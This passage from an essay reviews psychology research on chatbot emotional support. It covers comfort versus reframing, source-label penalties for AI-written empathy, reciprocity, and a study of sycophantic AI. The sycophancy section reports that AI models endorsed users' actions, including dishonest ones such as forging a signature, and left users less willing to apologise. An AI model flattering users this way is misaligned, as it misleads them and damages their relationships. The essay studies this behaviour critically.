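Nils and Rimé tested this idea with 89 psychology students, who each brought a close friend, partner or sibling. The companion watched a distressing film about child prostitution, cruelty in livestock markets and Nazi concentration camps. Meanwhile, the student read instructions for the five- to ten-minute conversation the two would have afterwards. Some students had to be warm and sympathetic, and others had to stay detached. In each group, some also had to offer a more hopeful view of the film, while others gave no opinion. The hopeful view, which the researchers call reframing, included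 the facts that pictures like these had helped to close the cattle markets and toughen laws on child abuse, and that human beings also develop vaccines and fight poverty.

The companions answered questions straight after the conversation. Two days later, all but eight came back, watched the film again and answered the same questions. The table compares everyone who had a warm conversation with everyone who had a detached one, and everyone who heard the hopeful view with everyone who did not.

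| | Warm or detached listener | Reframing or no reframing |
|---|---|---|
| *Straight after the conversation* | | |
| Upset by the film (1 to 10) | 7.01 or 6.23 | 6.17 or 7.10 |
| Negative feelings (1 to 5) | 2.50 or 2.26, not quite significant | 2.23 or 2.54 |
| Belief in human goodness (1 to 7) | No significant difference | 3.81 or 3.44 |
| Closeness to the listener (1 to 7) | 6.46 or 5.95 | No significant difference |
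| Loneliness (20 to 100) | 30.6 or 35.1 | No significant difference |
| *Two days later* | | |
| Upset by the film | No significant difference | 5.70 or 7.08 |
| Negative feelings | No significant difference | 2.24 or 2.55 |
| Belief in human goodness | No significant difference | 3.86 or 3.41 |
| Closeness and loneliness | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| How much the conversation had helped (1 to 7) | 4.51 or 3.96, not quite significant | No significant difference |

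Warmth brought people closer and made them less lonely, but only for a while. The relief from a companion chatbot similarly seemed to have worn off by the next day. Warmth didn't make the film less upsetting, and people with warm listeners were more upset at first. Reframing had no effect on closeness or loneliness, but two days later it still made the film less upsetting by 1.38 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations.

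The last row of the table is the most relevant to AI. People who talked to warm listeners tended to agree more that the conversation had made them feel better, reduced their negative feelings and changed their perspective, but their other answers showed no reduction in negative feelings or change in perspective. People can evidently feel helped by a conversation that leaves the event just as upsetting, so users' reports that a chatbot helped them are weak evidence of recovery.

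Other experiments support the same conclusion. In a 2004 experiment that Nils and Rimé describe, Lepore and colleagues showed people an upsetting film. Participants then talked to a listener who challenged their view of it, talked to one who validated it, talked alone, or did not talk. Only those with the challenging listener recovered better than those who had not talked. Batenburg and Das (2014), in *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, found that messages that helped people see a stressful experience differently reduced their distress, while emotional support reduced it no more than silence did.

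But Nils and Rimé's experiment doesn't show that validation is useless. In the script for the hopeful view, students had to insist that the companion's feelings were "completely normal and legitimate", and the detached students had the same script. So everyone who heard the hopeful view also heard some validation, and the reframing might have worked less well without it.

The film also suited reframing unusually well because the researchers could supply good news about it, whereas there may be none for a man whose brother is dying. After ten minutes of hearing a close friend emphasize the positive, some companions may have been reluctant to admit how upset they still were. That reluctance is less likely to explain the results two days later, when the companions had just watched the film again.

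### Endorsement and the will to make up

Comfort that merely fails to bring recovery does little harm. Endorsement could do more harm, because it may discourage people from dealing with the cause of their stress. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied this possibility in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026).

The researchers first tested 11 AI models, which affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The main measure counted only replies that openly approved or disapproved of what the user had done. Even when users mentioned harmful or dishonest acts, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a document, 47% of the replies that took a side approved. They ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the figures describe the models of that time.

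The models rarely told users explicitly that they were right, so approval can be hard to spot. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives the example of a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The reply called this "unconventional" but attributed it to a "genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in a conflict that someone had described on a forum, where readers had judged that person to be in the wrong. They read a reply that approved or disapproved of the person's actions. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an approving or disapproving version of GPT-4o, over eight rounds of messages. Afterwards, they rated from 1 to 7 how far they had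 been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of approval on feeling in the right | Effect of approval on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, replies in a warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 points (62%) | −1.34 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 points (43%) | −1.04 points (21%) |
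| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment. If the 0.49-point drop is about 10%, average willingness to repair was roughly 4.9 after disapproval and 4.4 after approval. Both averages are above the middle of the scale, so the approving version made people less willing to make up but did not make most of them unwilling.

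Some participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had used the disapproving system, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had used the approving one. This may be partly because the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Participants still rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also called the approving and disapproving systems objective equally often, so they seem not to have noticed the flattery.

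What these effects show depends on how the researchers made the disapproving replies. For the imagined conflicts, they took replies in which GPT-4o had excused the writer and had GPT-4o rewrite them in the same style to say that the writer was in the wrong, using the arguments of the human readers who had thought so. For the real conflicts, according to the 2025 preprint, they instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

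The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition. Some of the gap may have arisen because criticism made people doubt themselves, but the results can't show how much. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

In the third experiment, nobody knew who had been in the right. The disapproving version criticised every participant, including any whom the other person had treated badly. Persuading those participants to apologise would not fit their problem either. Because everyone received criticism, it was no more informative than praise given to everyone. The first two experiments are better evidence that endorsement can mislead, because the criticism in them matched the judgement of most human readers.

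*In defense of social friction* (2026), Perry's commentary in the same issue of *Science*, draws a broader lesson about social friction, the discomfort of dealing with people who disagree or disapprove. Perry told Scientific American, in *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, that friction is unpleasant "but we learn from it", and that people who get distorted feedback from AI will become less able to navigate the real social world. In Stanford's account, Cheng similarly worries that AI makes it easy to avoid friction with other people, even though that friction can be good for a relationship.

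If Perry is right, the main harm would build up over many conversations. A man who avoids one awkward talk with his sister loses little, but after years of avoiding such talks he may no longer know how to have one. Single-session experiments can't test this, and even the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues covers only the beginning of that process. Friction, like praise, is informative only when it is selective, so a boss who shouts at everyone teaches them almost nothing.

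### A well-liked template

To fit support to a problem, a helper has to find out what the problem is. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) examined what AI models write to people who ask for support. They divided replies into ten tactics, including validation, paraphrasing, advice, questions and self-disclosure, and recorded the order in which they appeared.

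In the first study, three models and a group of people with a background in psychology answered 101 Reddit posts. Most of the models' replies followed the same template. They paraphrased the post and validated the writer's feelings, sometimes after expressing sympathy, then alternated between advice or information and further reassurance. The template matched 83 to 90% of the models' replies and 40% of the people's. In a second study, with newer models and 1,000 posts, it matched 60 to 83% of the models' replies but only 6% of popular replies by Reddit users. Those users often talked about their own experiences instead, which the models in the first study never did.

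Across the two studies, each model included validation in 89 to 96% of its replies. In the first study, independent raters found the models' replies more empathic than those written by people, by about 0.4 standard deviations. These raters had not written the posts, so their ratings show that people like the models' template, but not whether it helped anyone.

A reply that follows a template can still fit the problem. One reply to someone whose rage at a video game had led to self-harm began with the usual sympathy and validation, then suggested time limits, regular breaks, exercise and professional help, all of which suit the problem. Most of the models' replies included advice, not just comfort.

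However, the models rarely asked questions. In the first study, questions appeared in 5.9% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies, 10.9% of Llama 3.1's and 0.9% of Qwen 2.5's. The setting may partly explain this, since each model wrote a single reply to a post, with no further exchange expected. But a reply without questions has to rely on the writer's account, which often leaves out the other side of a quarrel.

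### Three replies to the same quarrel

The type of reply can matter a lot, as the example of the man who missed his sister's birthday dinner shows. Suppose he had promised to come, she had moved the date to suit him, and they haven't spoken for a week. He is sleeping badly because the quarrel feels threatening and he thinks he must respond but doesn't know how.

The dinner is now beyond his control, but he can still end the silence. Under optimal matching, he should therefore get comfort for his regret and help working out what to do about the silence. He tells a chatbot only that he had to work late and that she screamed at him.

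In the validation-only case, the chatbot replies, "It makes sense that her shouting hurt you." He feels less foolish for being upset, and he may sleep better that night. But his sister is as angry as before and he still has no idea how to respond, so the quarrel should look nearly as threatening in the morning. Being calmer might help him think of ringing her, but otherwise the reply does nothing about the cause of his stress. He may also take it as agreement that he was right. If people take neutral replies as approval, some will take sympathy for their feelings that way too.

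*Validation with endorsement.* The chatbot adds, "You were right to stay and finish the job." This may lower his stress more than validation alone, because he can now blame his sister for the quarrel and stop thinking he has to respond. But not responding harms the relationship. He waits for her to apologise while she waits for him, and the silence that was keeping him awake continues. He will be stressed again when their mother invites them both to lunch.

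A rough calculation suggests how much this could matter. Suppose his sister would make up with him this week with probability 0.8 if he apologised and 0.3 if he didn't. If he is as likely to apologise as the letter writers in Cheng and colleagues' research, the chance of making up is

- after disapproval, 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.675
- after approval, 0.50 × 0.8 + 0.50 × 0.3 = 0.55

With these invented probabilities for the sister, endorsement would leave one more quarrel in every eight unresolved. The effect on a single quarrel is modest, but a person who takes every quarrel to a chatbot would run that added risk each time.

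*Validation with a question.* After the same validating sentence, the chatbot asks, "What do you think the dinner meant to her?" This may make him feel worse at first, because he remembers that she moved the date for him and feels guilty. But he can now see her shouting as disappointment, which is less threatening than contempt, and he can do something about it, such as apologising and offering to take her out on Saturday. Of the three replies, only this one is likely to both change how he sees the quarrel and help end it.

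The question would also be useful if his sister were in the wrong. If he answers that she screams at him about something every week, the chatbot has a reason to help him set limits, and telling him that he did nothing wrong might be accurate. A chatbot that always disapproved would fail him here as badly as endorsement failed him in the first version of the story.

No experiment has compared these three replies directly. The disapproving chatbot in the third experiment sometimes came close to the last one. In a sample conversation described by The Decoder, a user had not invited a sibling to something, and the chatbot brought up the sibling's perspective and encouraged the user to reflect. But the chatbot was also instructed to treat the user's actions as unjustified, so the results can't show how well a question would work without a verdict.

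### Whether comfort should come first

Nils and Rimé largely accept the objection that a person who has just been through a painful quarrel is in no state to consider anyone else's view. In the research they review, people stick to their first interpretation soon after an upsetting event, and mostly say they talk about it to get comfort and support. Nils and Rimé therefore suggest that comfort may be best at first and reframing later. It seems that skipping the comfort can also do harm, since the married people who expressed emotion but got some other kind of support saw their partner as insensitive.

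This objection is a good reason to begin with validation, but it is no reason to endorse what the man did. An AI system can tell him that his hurt makes sense without telling him he was right to stay at work.

The delay doesn't always have to be long, either. Some participants in Nils and Rimé's study got both warmth and reframing in one conversation minutes after watching a film. Two days later, they rated the film 6.09 out of 10 for how much it upset them, compared with 7.15 for those who got warmth alone. They also gave the conversation the highest average rating for helpfulness, 4.62 out of 7. These groups had only about 20 people each, so the comparison is rough. A film is also much easier to reconsider than a death in the family, after which people may need weeks of comfort before a new perspective helps.

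The later stage is less certain to come with a chatbot. A friend who comforts the man on Friday may ask on Sunday whether he has rung his sister. A chatbot usually waits for its user to come back, and if he comes back only when he is upset, he will want comfort again. Nils and Rimé expected the relief from purely comforting conversations to fade and the need to talk to return. It may therefore be safest to ask the question later in the same conversation, once he has calmed down.

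A planned experiment may show whether users would accept that. According to George Mason University's *FRX*, Jessica Kidd will test whether an AI system's empathic replies can include "prosocial friction" and still make people feel validated. Data collection was due to begin in autumn 2026. The results would be most informative if Kidd also asked participants several days later how upset they still were and whether they had done anything about the problem, because ratings taken straight after the conversation would probably favour comfort alone.

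## Whether identical words help less when they come from an AI system

Suppose the man who missed his sister's birthday dinner writes about the quarrel online and gets a reply saying it makes sense that her shouting hurt him. He might learn that a stranger took the time to write it, or that an AI system generated it. The words fit his problem equally well either way. If they comfort him less when he thinks an AI system generated them, the reason must be something he believes about the source.

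Psychologists have turned this comparison into an experiment. They give everyone the same reply, or replies generated in the same way, and randomly vary the source label, which is what they tell receivers about whether the message came from a person or an AI system. They then compare the two groups:

label effect = average benefit with the human label − average benefit with the AI label

If support works only when the giver gives something up, identical words should help more when they are attributed to a person, because a person gives up time to write a reply and an AI system gives up nothing. If only the fit between the words and the problem matters, the label should make no difference. The words could even help more when attributed to an AI system if people relax when nobody can judge them, as they seemed to in Raveendhran and Foulk's simulations.

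### The penalty for an AI label

In an early experiment, reported in *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak asked people to describe a difficult situation in their lives. Each participant got a reply from either another person or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time. The researchers labeled replies as human or AI regardless of who wrote them, so some people read a chatbot's words labeled as human and others read a person's words labeled as AI. Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, but the AI label made people feel less heard.

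According to a press release from USC (2024), the researchers' university, the gain from the chatbot's wording and the loss from the AI label were about the same size. Suppose, using invented scores, that a person's reply with a human label scores 5.0 for feeling heard, the chatbot's wording adds 0.5 and an AI label takes away 0.5. The chatbot's reply then scores 5.5 when people think a person wrote it, and 5.0 when they know the truth. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) note in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* that people in the 2024 experiment felt equally heard by either source when the labels were accurate. So even with the penalty, a chatbot's users can be no worse off than if they had written to an untrained stranger.

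*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of the human or AI label, with 6,282 participants across nine studies. An AI system generated the replies under both labels. In Study 1a, 725 participants described a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds while an AI system or another participant supposedly wrote back. The wording varied because each reply responded to that participant's story, but random assignment should make the replies equally good on average in both groups.

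People who thought a person had written the reply rated it 0.34 standard deviations more empathic than people who thought an AI had written it. They also rated it 0.43 standard deviations higher on positivity resonance, a measure of mutual warmth, trust and feeling uplifted. Both effects are fairly small. With a gap of 0.34, a randomly chosen person from the human-label group would give a higher rating than one from the AI-label group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

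Across the nine studies, people also found replies labelled as human more supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them. These effects held for short and long replies, different delays and several language models. They came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about the person.

Zhao (2025) also replicated the result as a doctoral student at Stanford, using replies written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*). With 272 participants, the gap between the human and AI labels was 0.47 standard deviations for empathy and 0.37 for positivity resonance. But average empathy ratings were above 8 out of 10 under both labels, so people who believed an AI had answered them still found the reply very empathic.

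When Rubin and colleagues offered participants an immediate AI reply or a later human one, they were willing to wait considerably longer for the human reply, and Nautilus reports that 40% would wait up to two years. A reply that late could do little to relieve the original distress. These participants may have wanted to know that a person had read their story, or they may have been expressing disapproval of machine empathy.

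The penalty also applies to words that aren't meant to comfort. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had German students answer increasingly personal questions and read a partner's answers to the same questions. The researchers had collected the partner's answers in advance from either real students or an AI system playing fictional ones. Among the 334 students in the label comparison, those who thought their partner was an AI system felt less close to it afterwards than those who thought their partner was human, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Closeness still rose in both groups, by 1.03 points on a nine-point scale for those who thought their partner was an AI system and 1.21 points for the others.

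### Experiments in which the label mattered less

By contrast, in Hu and colleagues' preregistered follow-up experiment on venting, the 279 participants gained about as much whether the replies were labeled as coming from a person or a chatbot. The equal rise in perceived support is surprising if people learn whom they can count on from what others give up to help them. However, the researchers had lightly edited the chatbot's replies shown under the human label so that they looked as if a person had written them. The texts were therefore not identical, and clumsy edits could have hidden a small advantage of the human label.

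The experiment could also have missed a small effect by chance. Zhao calculated that a study needs about 137 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.34 standard deviations. Hu and colleagues had about 140 per group if they split their participants evenly. In a simple comparison of two groups that size, they would probably have detected an effect as large as the one in Study 1a, but would have had only about a 40% chance of detecting one of 0.2 standard deviations.

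An older experiment makes it less likely that chance is the whole explanation. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that people in that experiment talked about their feelings for 25 minutes and benefited emotionally whether they believed their partner was a person or an AI system.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg found that labelling advice as AI-written did little harm even to people's ratings of it. They used 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, half by people and half by GPT-4, chosen because earlier readers had thought they sounded human. In the first experiment, 641 participants rated the advice for quality and for three kinds of empathy, and the label made no significant difference to any of the four ratings. In the second, with 500 participants, every page repeated the label and showed a symbol of a person or a robot. Advice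 with the AI label scored 0.26 standard deviations lower for quality and 0.21 lower for emotional empathy. The real author made a bigger difference than the label. GPT-4's advice scored 0.53 higher for quality than people's advice, whatever its label.

These results are closer to Rubin and colleagues' than they look. Festor's team counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.01. By the more common standard of 0.05, the second experiment shows a penalty on all four measures, and the first shows one for quality (p = 0.038). The researchers also excluded the 31% of participants in the first experiment who could not recall what they had been told about who wrote the advice, but those who remained may not have paid much attention to the label either.

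The table gives the advantage of the human label in standard deviations.

| Experiment | What people read | What they reported | Advantage of the human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues, Study 1a | A reply to their own experience | Empathy; positivity resonance | 0.34; 0.43 |
| Zhao | A reply to their own experience | Empathy; positivity resonance | 0.47; 0.37 |
| Kleinert and colleagues | A partner's answers to personal questions | Closeness | About 0.25 |
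| Festor, experiment 1 | Advice to somebody else | Quality; three kinds of empathy | None significant |
| Festor, experiment 2 | Advice to somebody else | Quality; emotional empathy | 0.26; 0.21 |
| Hu and colleagues | Replies to their own venting | Changes in stress, loneliness and perceived support | Little or none |

### Why the results differ

People can think less of a reply and still get as much relief from the conversation. Participants in Study 1a judged a single message, whereas Hu and colleagues measured how stress changed over a session in which people also put their problem into words. Suppose stress falls by 10 points, 8 of them because of the writing and 2 because of the replies. If the AI label makes the replies a quarter less effective, stress still falls by 9.5 points, and an experiment with 279 people is unlikely to detect the difference. It is plausible that writing provides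 most of the relief, because in Hu and colleagues' earlier experiment a chatbot did no more for loneliness or perceived support than journaling did.

The choice of outcome can't explain everything, because Rubin and colleagues also found that the label changed the emotions people reported. But feeling slightly warmer after reading a message is very different from suffering less harm from stress.

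It also matters whether the reader is the one in trouble. Festor's participants were rating advice to an imaginary friend, so whether the author cared made no difference to their own lives. It may matter a great deal to a woman who has just described her father's illness. Festor's team acknowledged that people in real need of empathy might respond differently. Much of the research shares this weakness. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* cites a review of 15 studies comparing empathy from AI and from health professionals, with the caution that the ratings often came from people other than the patients. This weakness can be only part of the reason Festor's team found a smaller penalty than Rubin and colleagues, because Hu and colleagues' participants were venting about their own lives and the label still made little difference to them.

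The effect of an AI label also depends on the type of empathy. Psychologists distinguish understanding what someone feels (cognitive empathy) from sharing the feeling (emotional empathy) and wanting to help (motivational empathy). In Zhao's replication, the AI label significantly lowered ratings of sharing and caring but not of understanding. Rubin and colleagues found the same pattern in their Study 1b, though not in Study 1a. In Festor's second experiment, the penalty was also clearest for emotional empathy.

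This pattern doesn't fit well with the argument that replies help less when they take no effort. Working out how a stranger feels takes effort, so if people were mainly penalizing effortless replies, they should lower their ratings for understanding about as much as for caring. It seems more likely that they doubt a machine has feelings to share. Some of the penalty may reflect only that doubt. A man who reads "I feel sad with you" from an AI system may give it a low score for sharing his feelings because he thinks the system has no feelings, and still be comforted.

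### What remains in dispute

Researchers now largely agree on the basic findings. Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026) review them in *AI-Generated Empathy*, whose authors include both Inzlicht, who defends empathic AI, and Perry, who criticises it. They report that people rate AI-written text as more empathic than human-written text, but rate a text as less empathic if they think an AI system wrote it. They call it a paradox that people still prefer human empathy.

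In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026), Dartmouth psychologist Mark Thornton questions what the high ratings mean and compares them to the wisdom of the crowd. In the standard example, which APS recounts, the statistician Francis Galton collected hundreds of guesses about the weight of a cow at a livestock fair in 1906. The average was remarkably accurate because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. If the errors are independent, averaging *n* guesses divides the typical error by √n, so 400 guesses would make it 20 times smaller.

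Thornton thinks a language model roughly averages the many examples of human comfort in its training data. One person's reply may be too blunt and another's too gushing, and the model's reply falls between them. On this view, people who prefer the AI's reply are choosing a blend of many people's empathy over one person's attempt. The template that Gueorguieva and colleagues found in models' replies fits this account. But companies also train models on people's ratings of replies, which could make the models' replies more likeable than an average would be.

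If Thornton is right, real people once made an effort to write comforting words like these, but they made it for somebody else, so it isn't evidence that anyone cares about the man with the angry sister. A blend is also not designed for anyone in particular. His oldest friend, who knows how he behaves when he feels guilty, might write something clumsier that suits him better, and outside raters would not notice this.

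Thornton also compares AI empathy to a placebo. A sugar pill may make patients feel better, but many doctors would be uneasy about prescribing one in secret. Thornton likewise argues that even clear benefits may not justify using AI for empathy. The comparison fits people in these experiments who read a chatbot's words labeled as human. Any extra comfort they got depended on a false belief, so an honest chatbot could not provide it. The comparison fits less well for people who knew the source, since a good suggestion about how to approach his sister would help the man whether it came from a person or a chatbot.

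The cause of the penalty is also unsettled. APS Observer's *Teaching* column, which summarises the review's 23 studies, mentions distrust of new technology and the belief that AI can't feel or care. If distrust is the cause, the penalty should shrink as people get used to AI, and in Yin and colleagues' experiment it was smaller among people with a more positive view of AI. If the cause is that AI replies take no effort, there is no reason to expect it to shrink, because the replies will be just as effortless in ten years. Zhao's replication, from late 2025, found no sign that the penalty was shrinking, but its participants were much older than the original ones (a median age of 46.5, compared with a mean of 28.4), and older people may be slower to change their minds about AI.

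### What else the label changes

Labelling a message as AI-written is a poor way to test whether the sender's effort matters, because the label changes several beliefs at once. Readers may conclude that the message took no effort, but also that its author doesn't really understand them, has no feelings or has poor judgement. Any of these beliefs could make the message less comforting.

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Reis, Reis and Kunde found that people rated medical advice as less empathic (by 0.27 standard deviations) and less reliable (by 0.28) when it was labelled as coming from AI rather than from a human. Participants found the advice equally easy to understand under either label. A patient who doubts that advice is correct will take less comfort from it, however much work went into it.

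The label can also change what the receiver does. In Kleinert and colleagues' experiment, students wrote shorter answers when they thought their partner was an AI system, and the researchers took this as a sign of lower motivation. The students may therefore have felt less close partly because they put in less effort themselves, regardless of how much effort they thought their partner made.

The test also assumes that people see an AI system's replies as effortless, but apparently many don't. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht let people choose between human and AI replies, labelled every reply truthfully and asked how much effort had gone into it. In all four studies, participants thought the AI replies had taken more effort, by 0.2 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The texts differed, so the AI replies may just have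 looked more thorough. Participants may also have found it odd to be asked about a machine's effort and answered as if a person had written the words.

Perceived effort was nevertheless closely linked to how heard people felt. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort was associated with feeling 1.09 points more heard for human replies and 0.72 for AI replies, on a seven-point scale. Effort therefore seems to matter more when it comes from a person, as the argument about costly support implies. But these are correlations, and readers may have assumed that a reply took more effort because they liked it.

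### Changing the effort and keeping the person

A better test of whether effort matters would keep the giver human and change only the effort. Perry's experiments come closest. They varied the effort of both the person telling a story and the person responding to it, and Perry reports in a conference abstract that perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support. The abstract gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, and it leaves open whether the assigned effort had these effects or only the perceived effort did. Perceived effort could again be partly a result of liking the reply.

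Replies that a person writes with AI's help offer another way to separate effort from humanity, because the writer still has feelings. Rubin and colleagues found that people rated a reply presented as human less empathic and supportive when they suspected that AI had helped write it. *Empathy as a predictive signal* attributes these lower ratings to what empathy predicts about commitment. But the suspicions weren't randomly assigned, and a bland reply could have caused both the suspicion and the low rating. Zhao looked for the same link and found only a weak tendency that could easily have been due to chance.

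Reis, Reis and Kunde did randomly assign the information about the advice's source. Advice attributed to a person using AI scored 0.26 standard deviations lower for empathy than advice attributed to a person alone, and no higher than advice attributed to AI alone. This fits the cost argument if help from AI makes a reply too easy to be good evidence of care. But reliability ratings fell by about as much, so people may just have distrusted the AI's contribution.

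These experiments are also an unusually hard test of the idea that effort matters as a sign of later help, because the supposed human was typically a stranger. Few people expect later help from an anonymous participant in an online study, so a small label effect between strangers is compatible with a large one between friends. A study of people who already know each other would be a better test. Researchers could tell Nora either that Tom wrote her a kind message himself or that he asked a chatbot to, and then ask how comforting it was and whether she would ring him if her car broke down at night. If effort matters as a sign of later help, the chatbot's involvement should make her less likely to say she would ring him, even if she finds the message just as comforting.

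## Whether giving support back is part of the benefit

Some psychologists think that supporting other people is part of what makes relationships good for us. If Tom sends Nora a kind message this month, she may get the chance to comfort him the next. A chatbot never needs comforting, so if these psychologists are right, even one that comforted its users perfectly would not give them this part of the benefit. The experiments on source labels did not test this idea, because participants had nobody to comfort in return.

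### Three meanings of reciprocity

Friends exchange personal disclosures. When Nora admits she is lonely in the new town, for example, Tom tells her he was lonely there too in his first year. Friends also return help, so after Tom has fetched Nora from the roadside, she might look after his cat while he is away. A friend may also be needed, in that someone would be worse off without her. If Nora is the only person Tom can talk to about his divorce, he needs her whether or not he has ever done her a favour.

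People use "reciprocity" to describe mutual disclosure, exchanging help and depending on each other, but these don't always occur together. Two strangers on a train may tell each other secrets without ever exchanging a favour. A newborn depends on its parents but discloses nothing and returns no help for years.

A chatbot can easily imitate personal disclosure, for example by writing that it felt homesick in its first term at university. Benefiting from a user's help is harder to imitate, because a user can type "I hope you feel better soon" but, as far as anyone knows, this does the chatbot no good. A company can simulate need, as toy makers did in the 1990s with virtual pets that "died" when children neglected them. A companion app could likewise tell a user that it had missed her. But she would be wrong to think that it needed her, because the system is no worse off if she stays away for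 a month.

### Giving and survival

The best-known evidence that giving matters comes from a study of older married couples. Brown, Nesse and colleagues (2003), in *Providing Social Support May Be More Beneficial Than Receiving It*, asked people what support they gave and received, then recorded who died over the next five years. Those who gave practical help to friends, relatives and neighbours, or emotional support to their spouse, were less likely to die. Receiving support made no difference once the analysis took giving into account.

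The University of Michigan's *People who give, live longer* reports that people who gave no help were more than twice as likely to die as people who gave some. About three-quarters of the participants had given some unpaid help outside the home in the previous year. Brown suggested that programmes meant to make people feel supported may need to focus on what they can do for others.

The obvious objection is that healthier people are more able to give support. An invented example shows how much of the result health alone could produce. Suppose that 150 older people are robust and 10% of them will die within five years, while 50 are frail and 40% of them will die in that time. Suppose also that helping others has no effect on survival, but frail people do less of it.

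| | Gave help | Gave no help |
|---|---|---|
| Robust people | 130, of whom 13 die | 20, of whom 2 die |
| Frail people | 15, of whom 6 die | 35, of whom 14 die |
| Everyone | 145, of whom 19 die (13%) | 55, of whom 16 die (29%) |

The people who gave no help died at more than twice the rate of those who gave some, even though helping protected no one. Researchers can avoid mistaking such a gap for a benefit of helping by comparing people of similar health. Brown and colleagues adjusted for health and found that giving still predicted survival, but illness not yet reported could have reduced both. Later meta-analyses also linked volunteering and caregiving to lower mortality, but combining observational studies doesn't remove a bias they share.

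*Giving to others and the association between stress and mortality* (2013), a later analysis of the same couples, tested whether giving support buffers stress. Stress was associated with a 30% higher death rate among people who had not helped others in the past year. Among people who had helped others, stress did not predict death. This is the pattern Cohen and Wills looked for, except that the protection came with giving support. The difference was only just significant, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.98 for a ratio that would be 1 if giving didn't buffer stress. Hidden health problems could also explain the pattern if they make people less able to help and more easily harmed by stress.

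Studies that compare the same person at different times avoid some of these problems, because a person's general health changes little from one day to the next. *Everyday helping is associated with enhanced mood but greater stress* found that people were in a better mood after helping someone, even when the researchers controled for their earlier mood. The effect size was 0.43 in one round of data collection but only 0.09 in another. Neither stress nor mood predicted who would help next, so happy people were apparently not just more inclined to help. But helping did not reduce momentary stress, and more effortful helping was associated with more stress.

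*We Feel Good*, a diary study of couples, likewise found that people felt slightly better on days when they gave their partner more support than usual, though their partners' positive mood did not improve. The paper also describes an experiment in which writing a supportive note lowered people's blood pressure but didn't make them feel less stressed. An experiment like this is the best answer to the objection about health, because people are randomly assigned to give support. But a brief change in blood pressure doesn't show that giving support helps people live longer.

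### Days of receiving without giving

If giving is part of the benefit, people should feel worse on days when they only receive. Gleason, Iida and colleagues (2003) tested this with 85 couples, who reported daily for four weeks on their moods and the emotional support they gave and received. People were in better moods on days when they gave support as well as received it. The researchers had predicted this because they thought giving support back could offset the distress that often goes with receiving it.

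A larger study found this only among older people. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Role of Emotional Support Equity in Marital Relationships*, analysed eight-day diaries from 672 married Americans aged 43 to 86. Their model, without the terms for daily stress, marital quality and similar things, was:

negative mood = a + b × gave support + c × received support + d × (gave × received)

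On days when people received support from their spouse, their negative mood was about 0.05 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4. If giving support back reduces this difference, *d* should be negative. The estimate was −0.011, which is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.67).

The result differed by age. People over 64 who had received support felt better if they had also given some that day. Among those who had received support, giving it made no significant difference between 47 and 64, and people under 47 felt worse if they had given it. Chen and colleagues had expected a benefit at every age. They suggest that people in their forties may be so short of time and energy that supporting a spouse becomes one more demand. This is plausible, but the average participant was 62, so the result for people under 47 probably depends on relatively few participants.

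Counting only same-day exchanges is also crude. A wife who comforts her husband on Monday may not need comfort herself until Thursday, and neither will necessarily feel that anything is unfair in the meantime. Shrout and colleagues point out that people may take hours or days to notice an imbalance, but a clumsy remark can spoil someone's mood within seconds.

What these findings imply for AI depends on why giving back helps. If it helps because it clears a debt, chatbot users lose nothing, since they have no debt to clear. If it restores a feeling of competence that receiving help has damaged, they lose something only when the chatbot's help made them feel incapable. If it shows people that they matter to somebody, chatbot users always lose that benefit. More than one explanation may be true. In *Daily Support Equity in Romantic Couples*, Bar-Kalifa, Pshedetzky-Shochat and colleagues argue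 that giving back affects people's moods and their relationships differently because the need for closeness is distinct from the need to feel competent.

### When a chatbot talks about itself

*Emotional Support from AI Chatbots* (Meng and Dai, 2021), an early experiment, tested whether a chatbot's support could be more helpful if the chatbot also talked about itself. People discussed something stressful in their lives with either a chatbot or a human, who responded with emotional support, self-disclosure in return, both or neither.

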